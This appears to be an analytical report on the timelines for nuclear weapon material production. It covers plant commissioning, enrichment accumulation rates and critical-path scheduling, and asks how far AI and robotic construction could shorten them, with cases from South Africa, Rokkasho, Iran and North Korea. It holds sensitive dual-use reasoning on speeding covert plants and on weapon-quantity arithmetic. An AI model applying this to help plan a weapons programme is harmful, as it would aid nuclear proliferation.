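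In August 1979, after nearly two and a half years of full operation, an unwanted chemical reaction in the process gas stopped the plant. It restarted in April 1980 but yielded no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Production of weapon material had stopped for 23 months, though the plant was out of action for only eight. Most of the other 15 months were probably spent waiting for the plant to settle, as it had taken ten months to do in 1977. A faster repair crew could have saved some of the eight months but could not have shortened the wait for the plant to settle.

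Centrifuge cascades reach a steady state far sooner, so this delay is specific to South Africa's process. The failure shows more generally that a plant can fail even after years of successful running. Stumpf says that apart from this incident the plant ran very smoothly throughout its life.

The breakdown also came too late to stop South Africa from building a bomb. In November 1979, while the Y-Plant was idle, South Africa put highly enriched uranium from the 1978–79 production into a nuclear device for the first time. A fault that appears after two years may not matter much to a state that wants only a few weapons.

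### Rokkasho: separating technical delays from regulatory ones

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited started building the Rokkasho plant in 1993 and planned to complete it in 1997. By May 2026 it had postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). In August, *News Watch* (2026), published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, reported that a 28th postponement was coming. Much of the delay has causes other than the difficulty of reprocessing, though people often cite Rokkasho as proof of that difficulty.

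The technical problems came mainly from the furnaces that turn liquid radioactive waste into glass. The Rokkasho plant began test operations in 2006, but problems with a furnace then halted them for about three and a half years. World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho steps forward* describes bricks falling from a furnace ceiling and molten glass containing waste sticking to surfaces inside. Metal residue also collected at the bottom of the furnace, and more built up when the company resumed a test.

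The furnaces were new at this size. Electricity Forum's *Hiccups causing major delays at nuclear plant* reports that Japanese engineers had modelled each one on a test furnace at Tokai, but made it more than five times as large. Most of the plant used French technology, but a former president of the company's predecessor said it had chosen domestic furnaces at the government's urging. The French type avoided the metal problem but lasted only 200 days, while the Japanese type was expected to last five years. Both glass lines passed their tests in 2013, about seven years after test operations began.

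By then Japan had tightened its nuclear safety standards after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the company had to show that Rokkasho met them. The regulator took until 2020 to finish examining the basic design and then began reviewing the details. One major cause of the 27th delay was the model of the ground under the plant, which the company needed for its earthquake calculations, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The company had to explain about 700 items to the regulator. The company's president admitted to a gap between what it thought it had to explain and what the regulator wanted to know.

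The technical and regulatory delays overlap in places. World Nuclear News' *Further delay for Rokkasho reprocessing plant* describes how the government asked for an additional report after metal built up in the furnace during the resumed test. A secret plant would have had the same buildup, but its staff could have carried on as soon as they were willing to take the risk. Roughly speaking, the delay was mostly technical in the seven years from 2006 to 2013 and has been mostly regulatory in the thirteen years since.

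Even the seven technical years overstate the delay a weapon program would have faced, because the equipment that failed treated waste left after the plutonium had been separated. A government in a hurry could have left the liquid waste in tanks, as the United States did at Hanford for decades. Rokkasho has never finished commissioning by the strict definition, but its test operations separated enough plutonium for a bomb long ago. Japan's official accounts list about 3.6 tonnes at the plant, all from those tests, or some 450 significant quantities.

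In December 2025 the company said it would postpone confirming the furnace's performance until after the plant was complete, and it is uncertain whether the regulator will agree. A member of the local assembly objected, telling Jiji Press that a plant is complete only once the furnace is known to work. The company also expects output to rise slowly. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the company's January 2026 plan has the plant treating 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028 and reaching 400 tonnes in the year that begins in April 2030. The 28th postponement will presumably push those dates back.

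### When the operators have done it before

Iran started its later cascades much faster than its early ones. It started Fordow with 348 centrifuges in December 2011 and was running another 348 there by the end of January 2012. The machines were IR-1s, which its staff had been operating for years.

The same was true of a newer model in 2022. The IAEA reported in early August that Iran had finished installing three cascades of the IR-6 at Natanz's main plant, and the first was enriching by the end of that month. Iran had already used the IR-6 elsewhere. Installation was also fast. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a finding by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran had 4,000 advanced centrifuges installed in October 2022, 44 percent more than in late August. That is an increase of about 1,200 machines in two months or less.

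A later case at Fordow shows that the time between installing a cascade and starting it may not reflect technical difficulty. Iran installed eight IR-6 cascades there between June and late August 2024, but had not fed uranium into any of them when the IAEA reported at the end of August. Iran had started an IR-6 cascade within weeks two years earlier, so a political decision to wait is at least as likely as a technical problem. IAEA reports also describe a plant only at particular times, usually weeks or months apart. They support an estimate of "within weeks" for starting a familiar centrifuge in a plant that is already running, but not a more exact figure.

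These were also additions to working sites, with trained crews, spare parts and tested supporting systems. A new secret plant would have to commission its power, cooling and controls as well. North Korea had plenty of experience by 2024, but its Kangson annex showed no signs of operation until sixteen months after state media published photographs of the installed machines.

Developers lose much of the benefit of experience when they switch to a new centrifuge model. Iran started testing the IR-2m at its pilot plant in the spring of 2009 and began installing it in the main plant in February 2013, almost four years later. The pilot plant had been running since 2003, and Iran was still using it to test three more models in November 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant (PFEP)*.

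Scale can have a similar effect. South Africa used the Y-Plant as a test bed for a much larger enrichment plant meant to fuel a power station. Although the same organisation used the same basic process, the larger plant took four years, from 1984 to 1988, to go from the start of commissioning to full production. A team seems to save the most time when it repeats a plant closely, at about the same size and with the same machines.

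### What AI could shorten

*AI and Atoms* (He, 2023) argues that AI has "significant potential" to make the production of nuclear material more efficient, cheaper and safer, partly by borrowing applications from other industries. The argument is mainly about how well plants run, and it gives no evidence on how long they take to start. There seems to be no public measurement of AI's effect on commissioning an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The case that AI could shorten commissioning therefore has to rest on what takes up the time.

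A simple model treats commissioning as a series of faults that operators meet one after another:

commissioning time = number of faults × (time for a fault to appear + time to find its cause + time to repair and retest)

Suppose there are twelve faults, and finding the cause, repairing it and retesting take ten days each. Commissioning then takes 360 days. If AI cut the search for each cause from ten days to one, the total would be 252 days. If simulation also let the designers remove half the faults before installation, it would be 126 days, a little over a third of the original. These numbers are invented, but preventing faults is probably worth more than diagnosing them quickly, because a fault that never occurs also needs no repair or retest.

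Software would most plausibly help by diagnosing faults. A large plant produces more instrument readings than its staff can study, and a fault may show up several steps away from its cause. Software that compares all the readings at once could narrow the search for that cause. It would help most where experts are few, as is likely in a secret program.

Simulation works well when engineers understand the physics and know how the plant was actually built. It would probably reveal design mistakes, such as undersized equipment. It would be less likely to reveal a bad weld or a batch of poorly made parts, because the simulation is based on the drawings and these faults depart from them.

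Working around the clock would save less time in testing than in digging, because centrifuges already run day and night once started. It would save time when a test ends overnight and the result would otherwise wait until morning for someone qualified to judge it.

AI could make the largest difference by carrying experience from one plant to the next. Operators learn things by hand and ear that they never write down, and a state that builds a second site has to split its experts or train new ones. An AI system that had followed every test at the first plant could advise crews at several later plants at once. China's second reprocessing plant at Jinta took about half as long to build as its first, with no reported use of AI, which suggests that experience from one plant can speed up the next. It is unclear how much of that experience is recorded and how much exists only as people's skills.

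### What would still take time

An AI system for diagnosing faults needs examples of past failures to learn from, and a state's first plant has none. Commercial enrichment companies keep such records secret. Iran and North Korea have their own, but a newcomer would start with general engineering knowledge and perhaps some data from similar machinery, so AI would help newcomers least. Sabotage could also corrupt the data the system uses. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges, and a diagnostic system that relied on those readings would have missed the damage too.

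Operators can learn some things only by running the plant. If no machine fails during N machine-months of operation, a statistical rule of thumb puts the monthly failure rate below 3 ÷ N with about 95 percent confidence. To show that fewer than 1 percent of centrifuges fail each month, operators therefore need about 300 machine-months without a failure, which could come from 300 centrifuges running for a month or 3,000 running for three days. A large plant can thus measure its rate of random breakdowns faster than a small one.

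Testing many parts at once for a short time does not reveal slow wear. If a part starts to crack after six months, running 3,000 of them for three days will not expose the problem. Engineers can sometimes age parts faster by overloading them, but an overloaded part may fail in a different way from one in normal use. Testing in parallel also doesn't work for equipment that a plant has only one or two of. Rokkasho had two glass furnaces, and more people or computers would not have made the residue in them build up any faster.

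The risk of damage also limits how fast a plant can be tested, because a failed test can destroy the equipment. Iran could lose 1,000 centrifuges and carry on because it had replacements, but a reprocessing crew that contaminates a cell or breaks equipment inside it may face months of remote work. Robots built for high radiation could shorten those repairs, perhaps by a lot, but the crew would still need replacement parts. Faster testing is also riskier, so a cautious crew raises the load in small steps that let it stop in time. AI would speed this up only if the crew trusted it enough to take larger steps.

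The table sorts the delays by what the operators are waiting for.

| Delay | What operators are waiting for | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a fault | Information | Breakages at Natanz in 2009–10 | AI diagnosis; records from a similar plant |
| Learning how often machines break down at random | Information that needs running time | Natanz in 2007–08 | Running more machines at once |
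| Discovering wear or slow build-up | A physical process | Residue in Rokkasho's furnaces | A proven design; little else |
| Letting the process settle | A physical process | Ten months at the Y-Plant | A different enrichment process |
| Repairing or replacing equipment | Physical work and parts | Eight months at the Y-Plant | Spares; robots for work in radiation |
| Getting permission or a decision | People | Rokkasho's safety review; Iran's idle cascades | A change of policy |

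The physical waits delay a bomb only if they come before the plant has produced enough material for one. South Africa's major failure came after that point, and Rokkasho separated tonnes of plutonium despite the problems with its furnaces. This weakens the argument that faults that are slow to appear will protect other states from a country that builds quickly. A government that wants one or two bombs can accept a plant that would wear out in a year, provided it runs tolerably until then.

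Commissioning a cascade of familiar centrifuges at an established site already takes only weeks, so AI could save little time there. A copy of an existing plant at a new site might take a few months, or more than a year if the lag at Kangson had technical causes. A first plant takes longest, and one to three years is a reasonable range based on Natanz and the Y-Plant. It seems plausible that AI could cut that range by a third to a half if it removed most of the searching for causes and some of the faults. A larger cut would need failure data that first-time builders do not have today.

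## Accumulating enough material for a weapon

Once a plant runs steadily, the time it takes to produce enough material for a bomb depends on its yearly output, not on how quickly it was built. Published estimates suggest that a state with natural uranium and a few thousand modern centrifuges would need roughly three to seven months to produce enough for one weapon. Starting with uranium already enriched to 60 percent would reduce that to days.

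### The basic relation

time to a significant quantity = start-up allowance + amount needed ÷ output per year

The amount and the output can be in either kilograms of product or SWU, as long as both use the same unit. The start-up allowance is the time lost between first feed and steady production.

According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, VERTIC estimates that North Korea's plants at Yongbyon and Kangson together have a capacity of 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium. If a bomb takes 25 kg, and all the product is counted as uranium-235 for simplicity, the two plants could make enough for 15 bombs a year, or one every 24 days. A plant a tenth that size would make 37.5 kg a year and take eight months to make enough for one bomb.

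The simplification slightly understates the production time, because a significant quantity weighs nearly 28 kg at 90 percent enrichment. The large complex would need 27 days to produce that much, and the small plant about nine months.

At Heinonen's figure of 5,000 SWU per significant quantity, 90,900 SWU would yield 18 significant quantities a year instead of 15. Part of the gap may come from different assumptions about how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. Extracting more of it requires less uranium feed but more enrichment work. A 20 percent difference between careful estimates is therefore normal, even when they are based on the same assumptions about the machines.

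Analysts disagree about the machines in the new Yongbyon plant. At VERTIC's estimate of 160 kg a year, the plant alone would produce enough for a bomb in about two months. At Lair's estimate of 85 kg, it would take three and a half. 38 North cites a third estimate of 100 to 200 kg and adds that some of the capacity could go to fuel for a reactor at Yongbyon. If the new plant isn't yet enriching, VERTIC's total drops to about 215 kg a year, enough for one bomb every six weeks.

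These figures are all upper limits, and actual output over several years can be much lower. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) estimates that the first Yongbyon plant could have made about 540 kg of weapon-grade uranium by the end of 2020. Averaged over the ten years after North Korea showed the plant to Hecker, that is 54 kg a year, or enough for a bomb every five and a half months. The average includes the early years, when North Korea had not yet doubled the size of the hall and was still adding supporting equipment.

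### The start-up allowance

A new plant rarely goes straight to full output, as Natanz showed. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that output rises at a constant rate from zero to its full level. During the rise, the plant makes half as much as it would at full output, so a year-long rise adds six months to the time needed. The small plant in the example would need 14 months instead of eight.

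This rule works only if the plant reaches full output before it has made enough. A very large plant makes enough while output is still rising, and the time is then

time = √(2 × length of the rise × time needed at full output)

If the whole North Korean complex had started at once and taken a year to reach full output, it would have needed √(2 × 12 × 0.8), or about 4.4 months, to produce enough material for a bomb. That is more than five times the 24 days that simple division gives. Because of the square root, making the plant four times larger would only halve the time. How soon a large new plant produces its first bomb's worth of material therefore depends more on how well commissioning goes than on how many machines it has.

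### Iran Watch's hypothetical plants

After the strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch estimated how long two hypothetical secret plants would take to enrich enough uranium for five weapons. The larger plant has 3,132 centrifuges, about as many as Iran built Fordow to hold, and the smaller has half as many. Both use a mix of three advanced Iranian centrifuge models.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,566 centrifuges |
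|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22.4 tonnes | 496 days | 992 days |
| Enriched to 5% | 2.1 tonnes | 153 days | 305 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 167 kg | 15 days | 29 days |

These times exclude building the plant, installing the centrifuges, preparing them to run and starting them up. They are also based on every machine running continuously at its assumed output. For the shortest times in the table, even a modest start-up problem would add more time than the enrichment itself takes.

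At Iran Watch's 20 kg per weapon, dividing by five gives about 99 days for the larger plant to produce one weapon's worth from natural uranium, and 198 days for the smaller plant. By the IAEA's larger measure, the larger plant would need about four and a half months and the smaller about nine.

The time needed depends as much on the type of centrifuge as on the number. Iran Watch assumes centrifuges that each deliver 4 or 6.6 SWU a year, depending on the model. Iran's original IR-1 achieved about 0.8. A plant with 3,132 IR-1s would need about a year and a half to make one weapon's worth from natural uranium, instead of just over three months with the machines Iran Watch assumes. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 of the newer IR-2m machines would take four months per weapon, and that the same number of IR-6s, which are also newer and more powerful, would take two and a half.

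### Why an existing stock saves so much time

Iran Watch calculates that starting with uranium enriched to 5 percent eliminates about 69 percent of the enrichment work, and starting at 60 percent eliminates about 97 percent. The step from 60 to 90 percent takes so little work because most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent uranium-235 while keeping all seven, a plant has to remove 860 of the other atoms. Reaching 60 percent means removing another 128, and reaching 90 percent means removing only about four more. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but the proportions are similar. By 60 percent, very little uranium is left to process.

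The accumulation formula doesn't include construction speed, so a plant that robots build in six months enriches uranium no faster than an identical one that took three years to build. Starting with a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent cuts the "amount needed" in the formula by a factor of about 35. To accumulate material as quickly from natural uranium, a state would need 35 times as many centrifuges, or about 109,000 instead of 3,132.

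A stock also removes the conversion step before enrichment. Iran's 60 percent stock is already in the right form. To enrich natural uranium that it had not already converted, Iran would first need another conversion plant, because the June 2025 bombing heavily damaged its declared plant at Isfahan.

### Iran's stock

The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), has the latest detailed figures. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent that the agency thinks Iran held when the bombing began. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20 percent and about 6 tonnes enriched to up to 5 percent. No other country without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has accumulated uranium at 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

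*Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, by the agency's standard, Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. Iran Watch assumes a smaller amount per weapon, which would make the stock enough for thirteen.

Nobody outside Iran has checked the stock for almost eighteen months. In late October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA saw no sign of Iran rebuilding its nuclear sites, but that about 440 kg remained unaccounted for (Kossaify, 2026, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). According to Reuters, the IAEA called the lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern" in its November report. The agency says it cannot give the stock's current size, composition or location.

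Much of Iran's enriched uranium is probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was there, and in February the agency had reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) cites a CNN report that by June Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined the approaches to the uranium. American intelligence sources thought this would complicate any attempt to remove or destroy the material. It presumably also slows Iran's own access.

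If the tunnels really are blocked, accumulating enough material for a weapon could include digging out the existing stock. A state that has to clear rubble and mines for three months is in a very different position from one that can reach its stock in a week. Remotely operated or autonomous diggers could help with this dangerous work, although Isfahan is among the sites that foreign governments watch most closely.

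Iran would also need centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 of them and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the plants they hit, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But Iran Watch says that some of the nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges that were installed but not running at the time of the attack may be salvageable. It also calculates that if Iran had secretly made 10 percent more of these machines than it installed, Iran would have over 1,300 in storage. These numbers are speculative, but a small plant is enough if it is fed uranium already enriched to 60 percent. The smallest plant that Iran Watch considers, with 1,044 machines, would need only 45 days to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for five weapons.

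### Plutonium accumulates in the reactor

On the plutonium route, the reactor usually sets the pace. A common rule of thumb is that a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so

plutonium per year ≈ 0.9 g × megawatts of heat × days of operation

Analysts usually put the heat output of North Korea's small Yongbyon reactor at 20 to 25 megawatts. Running 300 days a year, it would make roughly 5 to 7 kg of plutonium a year and would need 14 to 18 months to make a significant quantity, 8 kg. Iran's 40-megawatt reactor at Arak, as first designed, would have needed about nine months. Frequent shutdowns would lengthen these times.

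The plutonium also arrives in batches. An enrichment plant can deliver its first kilograms while most of the work remains, but a reactor's plutonium becomes available only after reprocessing. North Korea still produces plutonium this way. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) reports that the IAEA assessed that the country ran a reprocessing campaign that year on fuel from the same small reactor.

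Suppose irradiation takes 16 months, cooling takes four and separation takes two. A separation plant that works twice as fast would shorten the 22-month total by one month. Finishing the plant a year early would not shorten it at all, because separation can't start until the fuel has been irradiated and cooled.

Stored spent fuel serves the same purpose as a stock of enriched uranium, because it has already been irradiated. For a state that can get such fuel, the time it takes to build a reprocessing plant matters a great deal.

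### Building more capacity

Robots could still shorten accumulation indirectly. If they make construction cheap and quick, a state could build a larger plant, or several, and divide the same work among more centrifuges. The calculations in the table support this up to a point. They scale Iran Watch's natural-uranium case proportionally, assuming 20 kg per weapon and allowing no time for start-up.

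| Centrifuges | Time for one weapon's worth | Weapons' worth per year | Natural uranium used per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,566 | 198 days | 1.8 | 8 tonnes |
| 3,132 | 99 days | 3.7 | 17 tonnes |
| 6,264 | 50 days | 7.4 | 33 tonnes |
| 12,528 | 25 days | 14.7 | 66 tonnes |

The first doubling adds 1,566 machines and saves 99 days, while the third adds 6,264 and saves only 25 days. A start-up period would reduce the gains further, unless the crew could commission all the cascades at once.

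Construction robots don't supply the centrifuges that a second hall would need. Iran Watch's inventories imply that Iran made at least 13,300 advanced centrifuges between February 2021 and May 2025, or about 3,100 a year. At that rate, a second set of 3,132 would take about a year to make. With the first set alone, Iran would need 496 days from the day that set was ready to produce enough material for five weapons. If it started at once and added the second set when it was finished, the total would fall to about 430 days, a saving of a little over two months. If it waited until it had both sets, the total would rise to 613 days. Iran would gain more from the second hall if it already had the extra centrifuges in storage, or if robots could also make centrifuges quickly, though that ability is so far conjecture.

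A larger plant uses the same amount of uranium per bomb but uses it faster, so mines and conversion plants, which also have to be built, must supply it faster. 38 North describes the first Yongbyon plant as relying on separate facilities to produce its feed and make its centrifuges. A state that starts with enriched uranium is also limited by the size of its stock. A stock of 440.9 kg at 60 percent is enough for ten to thirteen weapons, however many cascades the state builds. After that, it has to use material that takes more work to enrich.

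Added capacity is also easier to see because it needs more generators and cooling units, which CSIS could see from space at the new Yongbyon building. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* shows that analysts had identified the building as a likely enrichment plant by June 2025, only six months after digging began, though North Korea wasn't hiding it very hard. But according to Iran Watch, the risk of detection for any activity depends on how long it lasts as well as how conspicuous it is. If the daily risk rose in proportion to the plant's size, a plant twice as large that ran for half as long would be about as likely to attract notice during production.

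Making more plutonium requires a larger reactor or a second one, so a bigger separation plant would not help unless robots also sped up reactor construction.

Extra capacity is much more useful to a government that wants many weapons. Going from 3,132 to 12,528 centrifuges brings the first weapon's worth of material only 74 days closer, but it raises yearly production from under four weapons' worth to almost fifteen. North Korea, which already has a nuclear arsenal, seems to be building for this reason. Kim said in June 2026 that his party had decided to expand production capacity further, which may mean more centrifuge plants, according to 38 North.

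## How the stages add up when some are shortened

Halving the length of one stage rarely halves the length of the whole project. North Korea took 18 months to go from bare ground to installed cascades at its second Yongbyon plant. Builders who worked five times as fast would have cut that to about 13 months. Halving the time for work inside the finished building would have saved more. Neither change would have shortened commissioning or accumulation, which could then make up most of the remaining project time.

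### The critical path

To find a project's critical path, a planner lists each task, its length and the tasks that must come before it, then adds up every chain from start to finish. The longest total is the length of the project. Take an invented plant with six tasks:

| Task | Can start after | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the site | Nothing | 1 |
| Put up the building | Site | 5 |
| Make the equipment | Nothing | 8 |
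| Bring in power and cooling | Site | 7 |
| Install the equipment | Building and equipment | 4 |
| Test the plant | Installation, power and cooling | 3 |

Three chains of stages lead to a tested plant. The building chain takes 1 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13 months, the equipment-making chain takes 8 + 4 + 3 = 15, and the power and cooling chain takes 1 + 7 + 3 = 11. The plant takes as long as the longest chain, 15 months. The builders could finish two months late without delaying it, and planners call that spare time float.

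The next table shows what happens when some of the tasks take half as long.

| Tasks that take half as long | Building chain | Equipment chain | Power chain | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 15 | 11 | 15 months |
| Building | 10.5 | 15 | 11 | 15 months |
| Making the equipment | 13 | 11 | 11 | 13 months |
| Installation | 11 | 13 | 11 | 13 months |
| Making and installing the equipment | 11 | 9 | 11 | 11 months |
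| All three | 8.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 months |

Faster building alone doesn't shorten the project, because making the equipment is part of a longer chain of tasks. Halving the eight months of equipment-making saves only two months, because the building chain then becomes the longest. Once all three tasks go twice as fast, power and cooling determine when the project finishes, though under the original schedule they could have run four months late without delaying it.

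In real schedules, the longest chain of tasks is often only slightly longer than the next-longest. *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a building project with nine tasks that takes 30 units of time. The longest task, preparing the moulds and steel for concrete, takes 12. Halving it shortens the project only to 29 units, because another chain, which includes the trenches and sewers, already takes 29. *Best Practice 6*, part of the scheduling guidance from the American audit agency GAO, advises managers to watch near-critical paths, the chains almost as long as the longest, because they are likely to become the longest.

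### Speed-ups and minimum durations

A task also has a length below which extra effort doesn't help. A simple rule for a stage is

new length = old length ÷ speed-up, but never less than the minimum duration

If a building normally takes six months to construct and cannot be finished in less than two, doubling the construction speed reduces the time to three months. Tripling the speed reduces it to two months, and so does a tenfold increase.

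The earlier formula for concrete work is more accurate when someone knows how a stage splits between working and waiting, but outsiders seldom know that about a secret plant. The rule here needs only a guess at the stage's minimum length. However, it estimates larger time savings from robots, because it assumes the whole stage can speed up until it reaches that minimum.

### A model of a whole weapons project

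*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known public attempt to schedule an entire nuclear weapons project. The team, based mainly at the Naval Postgraduate School, estimated how long each task would take at normal speed and with extra resources, then calculated the earliest finishing date. Their schedule ends with a first small batch of finished weapons, which comes later than a significant quantity of material. The durations are engineering estimates, not records of a real project.

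Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, used the same model to study how other states could delay such a project. The imaginary country is medium-sized and developing, with power reactors, a modern chemical industry and its own uranium. Its project takes 260 weeks (five years) even with unlimited resources and no interference. Raising the budget from $380 million to $480 million does not change that, presumably because the tasks that determine the project's length already take as little time as possible.

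In the model, building an enrichment plant faster could bring the first weapons forward by at most 52 weeks. Highly enriched uranium is ready after about 192 weeks, and the first weapons follow 68 weeks later. A country that could buy the uranium would skip the enrichment project but still need 208 weeks. It would have to finish about 140 weeks of other preparation, which otherwise happens during enrichment, before starting the final 68 weeks.

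If robots made the uranium available a year sooner, the weapons would therefore be ready about a year sooner. If robots made it available three years sooner, the gain would still be only about a year, unless robots or AI also sped up the other preparation.

That limit probably does not hold for Iran. The country in the model starts from nothing, while Iran had done much of its weapon design by the early 2000s, and American intelligence thought in 2015 that the remaining work would take about a year. Enrichment could stay on Iran's critical path even if a new plant took only a few months. For a country with no earlier program, the model shows that a faster plant may not bring a bomb forward by the same amount.

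Its treatment of extra resources is less convincing. Brown and colleagues assume that each additional unit of resources shortens a task by the same amount until the task reaches its minimum duration. *Non-linear time-cost trade-off models of activity crashing*, a paper on construction schedules, argues that almost all models of this kind are wrong to assume straight-line or stepwise trade-offs. The minimum durations are also judgements about what people can do with ordinary equipment. Robots might shorten tasks below those minimums, which a bigger budget cannot do, so they could shorten the modelled project even though extra money barely does.

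The tasks most worth slowing down can lie off the critical path, though military planners who saw the model usually expected them to be on it. In a small example from Brown and colleagues, slowing a critical task by two weeks delays the project by two weeks, while slowing a noncritical task by six weeks uses up its two weeks of float and delays the project by four.

In the model's main case, slowing two well-chosen tasks lengthens the project from 260 weeks to 348, even though the country knows about the delays and rearranges its work. Every plan the model produced for delaying the project included "cascade loading", making it the most vulnerable task with the delays assumed. Construction robots would not do this task, because it is part of starting up the enrichment equipment rather than constructing the building. The length of each delay is also an assumption, so different figures could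 change the ranking.

### The second Yongbyon plant, shortened on paper

The second Yongbyon plant is a convenient baseline because its start and end dates are well established. North Korea spent about six months on the building and another twelve fitting it out. These stages ran mostly one after the other, so their lengths can be added.

The last two columns of the table extend the timeline to the first significant quantity. The first adds 1 to 16 months between installing the cascades and first feeding them, with the upper figure taken from the lag at the Kangson annex. The second adds 2 to 4 months of production, a range that roughly covers the competing estimates of the plant's capacity. Together, the two stages add 3 to 20 months.

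| Change | Building | Fitting out | Installed cascades after | Significant quantity if the rest takes 3 months | Significant quantity if the rest takes 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 18 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| Building five times as fast | 1.2 | 12 | 13.2 months | 16.2 months | 33.2 months |
| Fitting out twice as fast | 6 | 6 | 12 months | 15 months | 32 months |
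| Both | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 months | 10.2 months | 27.2 months |

Doubling the speed of fitting out saves six months. Building took only six months, so speeding it up cannot save more than that. Building five times faster saves 4.8 months, and building ten times faster saves only 0.6 months more.

With both changes, the time until the cascades are installed falls by 60 percent. The time until the plant has produced a significant quantity falls by about half if commissioning and accumulation go well, but by only 28 percent if they take as long as they may have at Kangson. In that slow case, these two stages take up just over half of the original schedule and almost three-quarters of the shortened one.

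The 1.2 months (about five weeks) for the building is too optimistic, because North Korea needed six weeks in 2026 for a much smaller extension at the same complex. If the real minimum were three months, the two fast-building cases would take 15 and 9 months to reach installed cascades, instead of 13.2 and 7.2.

It is also unclear how much of the twelve months of fitting out was spent working. The period ends with Kim's visit, and the last cascade may have been installed weeks earlier. Crews may also have spent part of the time waiting for centrifuges. CSIS saw signs of continuing work in the four months before April 2026, so the building was probably not idle then, but it may have been during the previous summer and autumn. If four of the twelve months were spent waiting, doubling the speed of the work would cut fitting out to eight months rather than six.

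### The three robotic cases

We can apply each of the three cases for robotic construction to the same baseline to see what it would change. In the table, "measured" figures come from dated images, "estimated" figures are inferred from incomplete evidence, and "assumed" figures were chosen for the calculation.

| Case | Building, months | Fitting out, months | Commissioning and accumulation, months | Total, months |
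|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 6 (measured) | 12 (estimated) | 3–20 (estimated) | 21–38 |
| Supervised machines | 5.5 (assumed) | 12 (estimated) | 3–20 (estimated) | 20.5–37.5 |
| Robotic site trades | 4.5 (assumed) | 9 (assumed) | 3–20 (estimated) | 16.5–33.5 |
| Robotic industry | 3–6, including fitting out (assumed) | Included in building | 3–20 (estimated) | 6–26 |

For supervised machines, the calculation assumes that six weeks of digging goes 1.5 times as fast, which saves two weeks. For robotic site trades, it assumes that half of each physical stage is labour, which goes twice as fast, and half is waiting, which takes as long as before. This saves four and a half months, whereas doubling the speed of the entire stages would save nine.

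The range for commissioning and accumulation is 17 months wide, which is more than the 12 to 15 months that even a robotic industry would save. Learning what happened at the Kangson annex during the sixteen months after North Korea displayed it would therefore narrow the forecast for a plant like this more than a better estimate of how fast robots can build. If the delay was technical, AI that halved it would cut the robotic-industry total from 26 months to 18. AI for diagnosing faults would have made no difference if North Korea was just short of uranium to feed the machines.

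Commissioning would take longer for a state building its first plant. Earlier first plants suggest one to three years, so a plant that a robotic industry built and fitted out in three to six months would take 15 to 42 months in total to reach steady operation. It might produce some material before then. Halving the commissioning time would cut the total to 9 to 24 months.

That would still be much shorter than the roughly seven years that earlier first plants took. Most of the time saved depends on the assumption that robots can make the equipment without years of development, and there is no evidence for that yet. If robots only built the hall, the plant would still take most of the seven years.

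If Iran can recover its 60 percent enriched uranium, the accumulation stage shrinks to days or weeks, and the total time depends almost entirely on how soon it could finish and commission a small plant. Saving a month of construction would then cut Iran's total by a larger share than if it had to start from natural uranium. Tunnelling would lengthen the total, because Iran's underground sites have taken far longer than six months to dig.

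### Starting cascades one at a time

In the tables so far, a plant starts up only after its last cascade is installed. At Natanz in 2007, however, Iran kept installing cascades while earlier ones were already enriching. Planners call this overlap fast-tracking, and it means that start-up has to wait only for the first part of installation.

Suppose a crew fitting out a plant like the second one at Yongbyon spends the first four months on power, cooling and other shared systems. It then installs cascades at a steady rate over the next eight months, testing each for a month before feeding it uranium. At Lair's lower estimate of capacity, the full plant needs about three and a half months to make a significant quantity.

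If nothing starts until everything is installed, the plant produces its first significant quantity 16.5 months after the shell is finished. If each cascade starts when it is ready, output rises gradually and the time falls to 12.5 months, according to the square-root rule for a plant that is still growing. The next table adds the effect of a crew that installs cascades twice as fast.

| Time spent installing cascades | Start after the last cascade is installed | Start each cascade when ready |
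|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 4 months | 12.5 months | 10.5 months |

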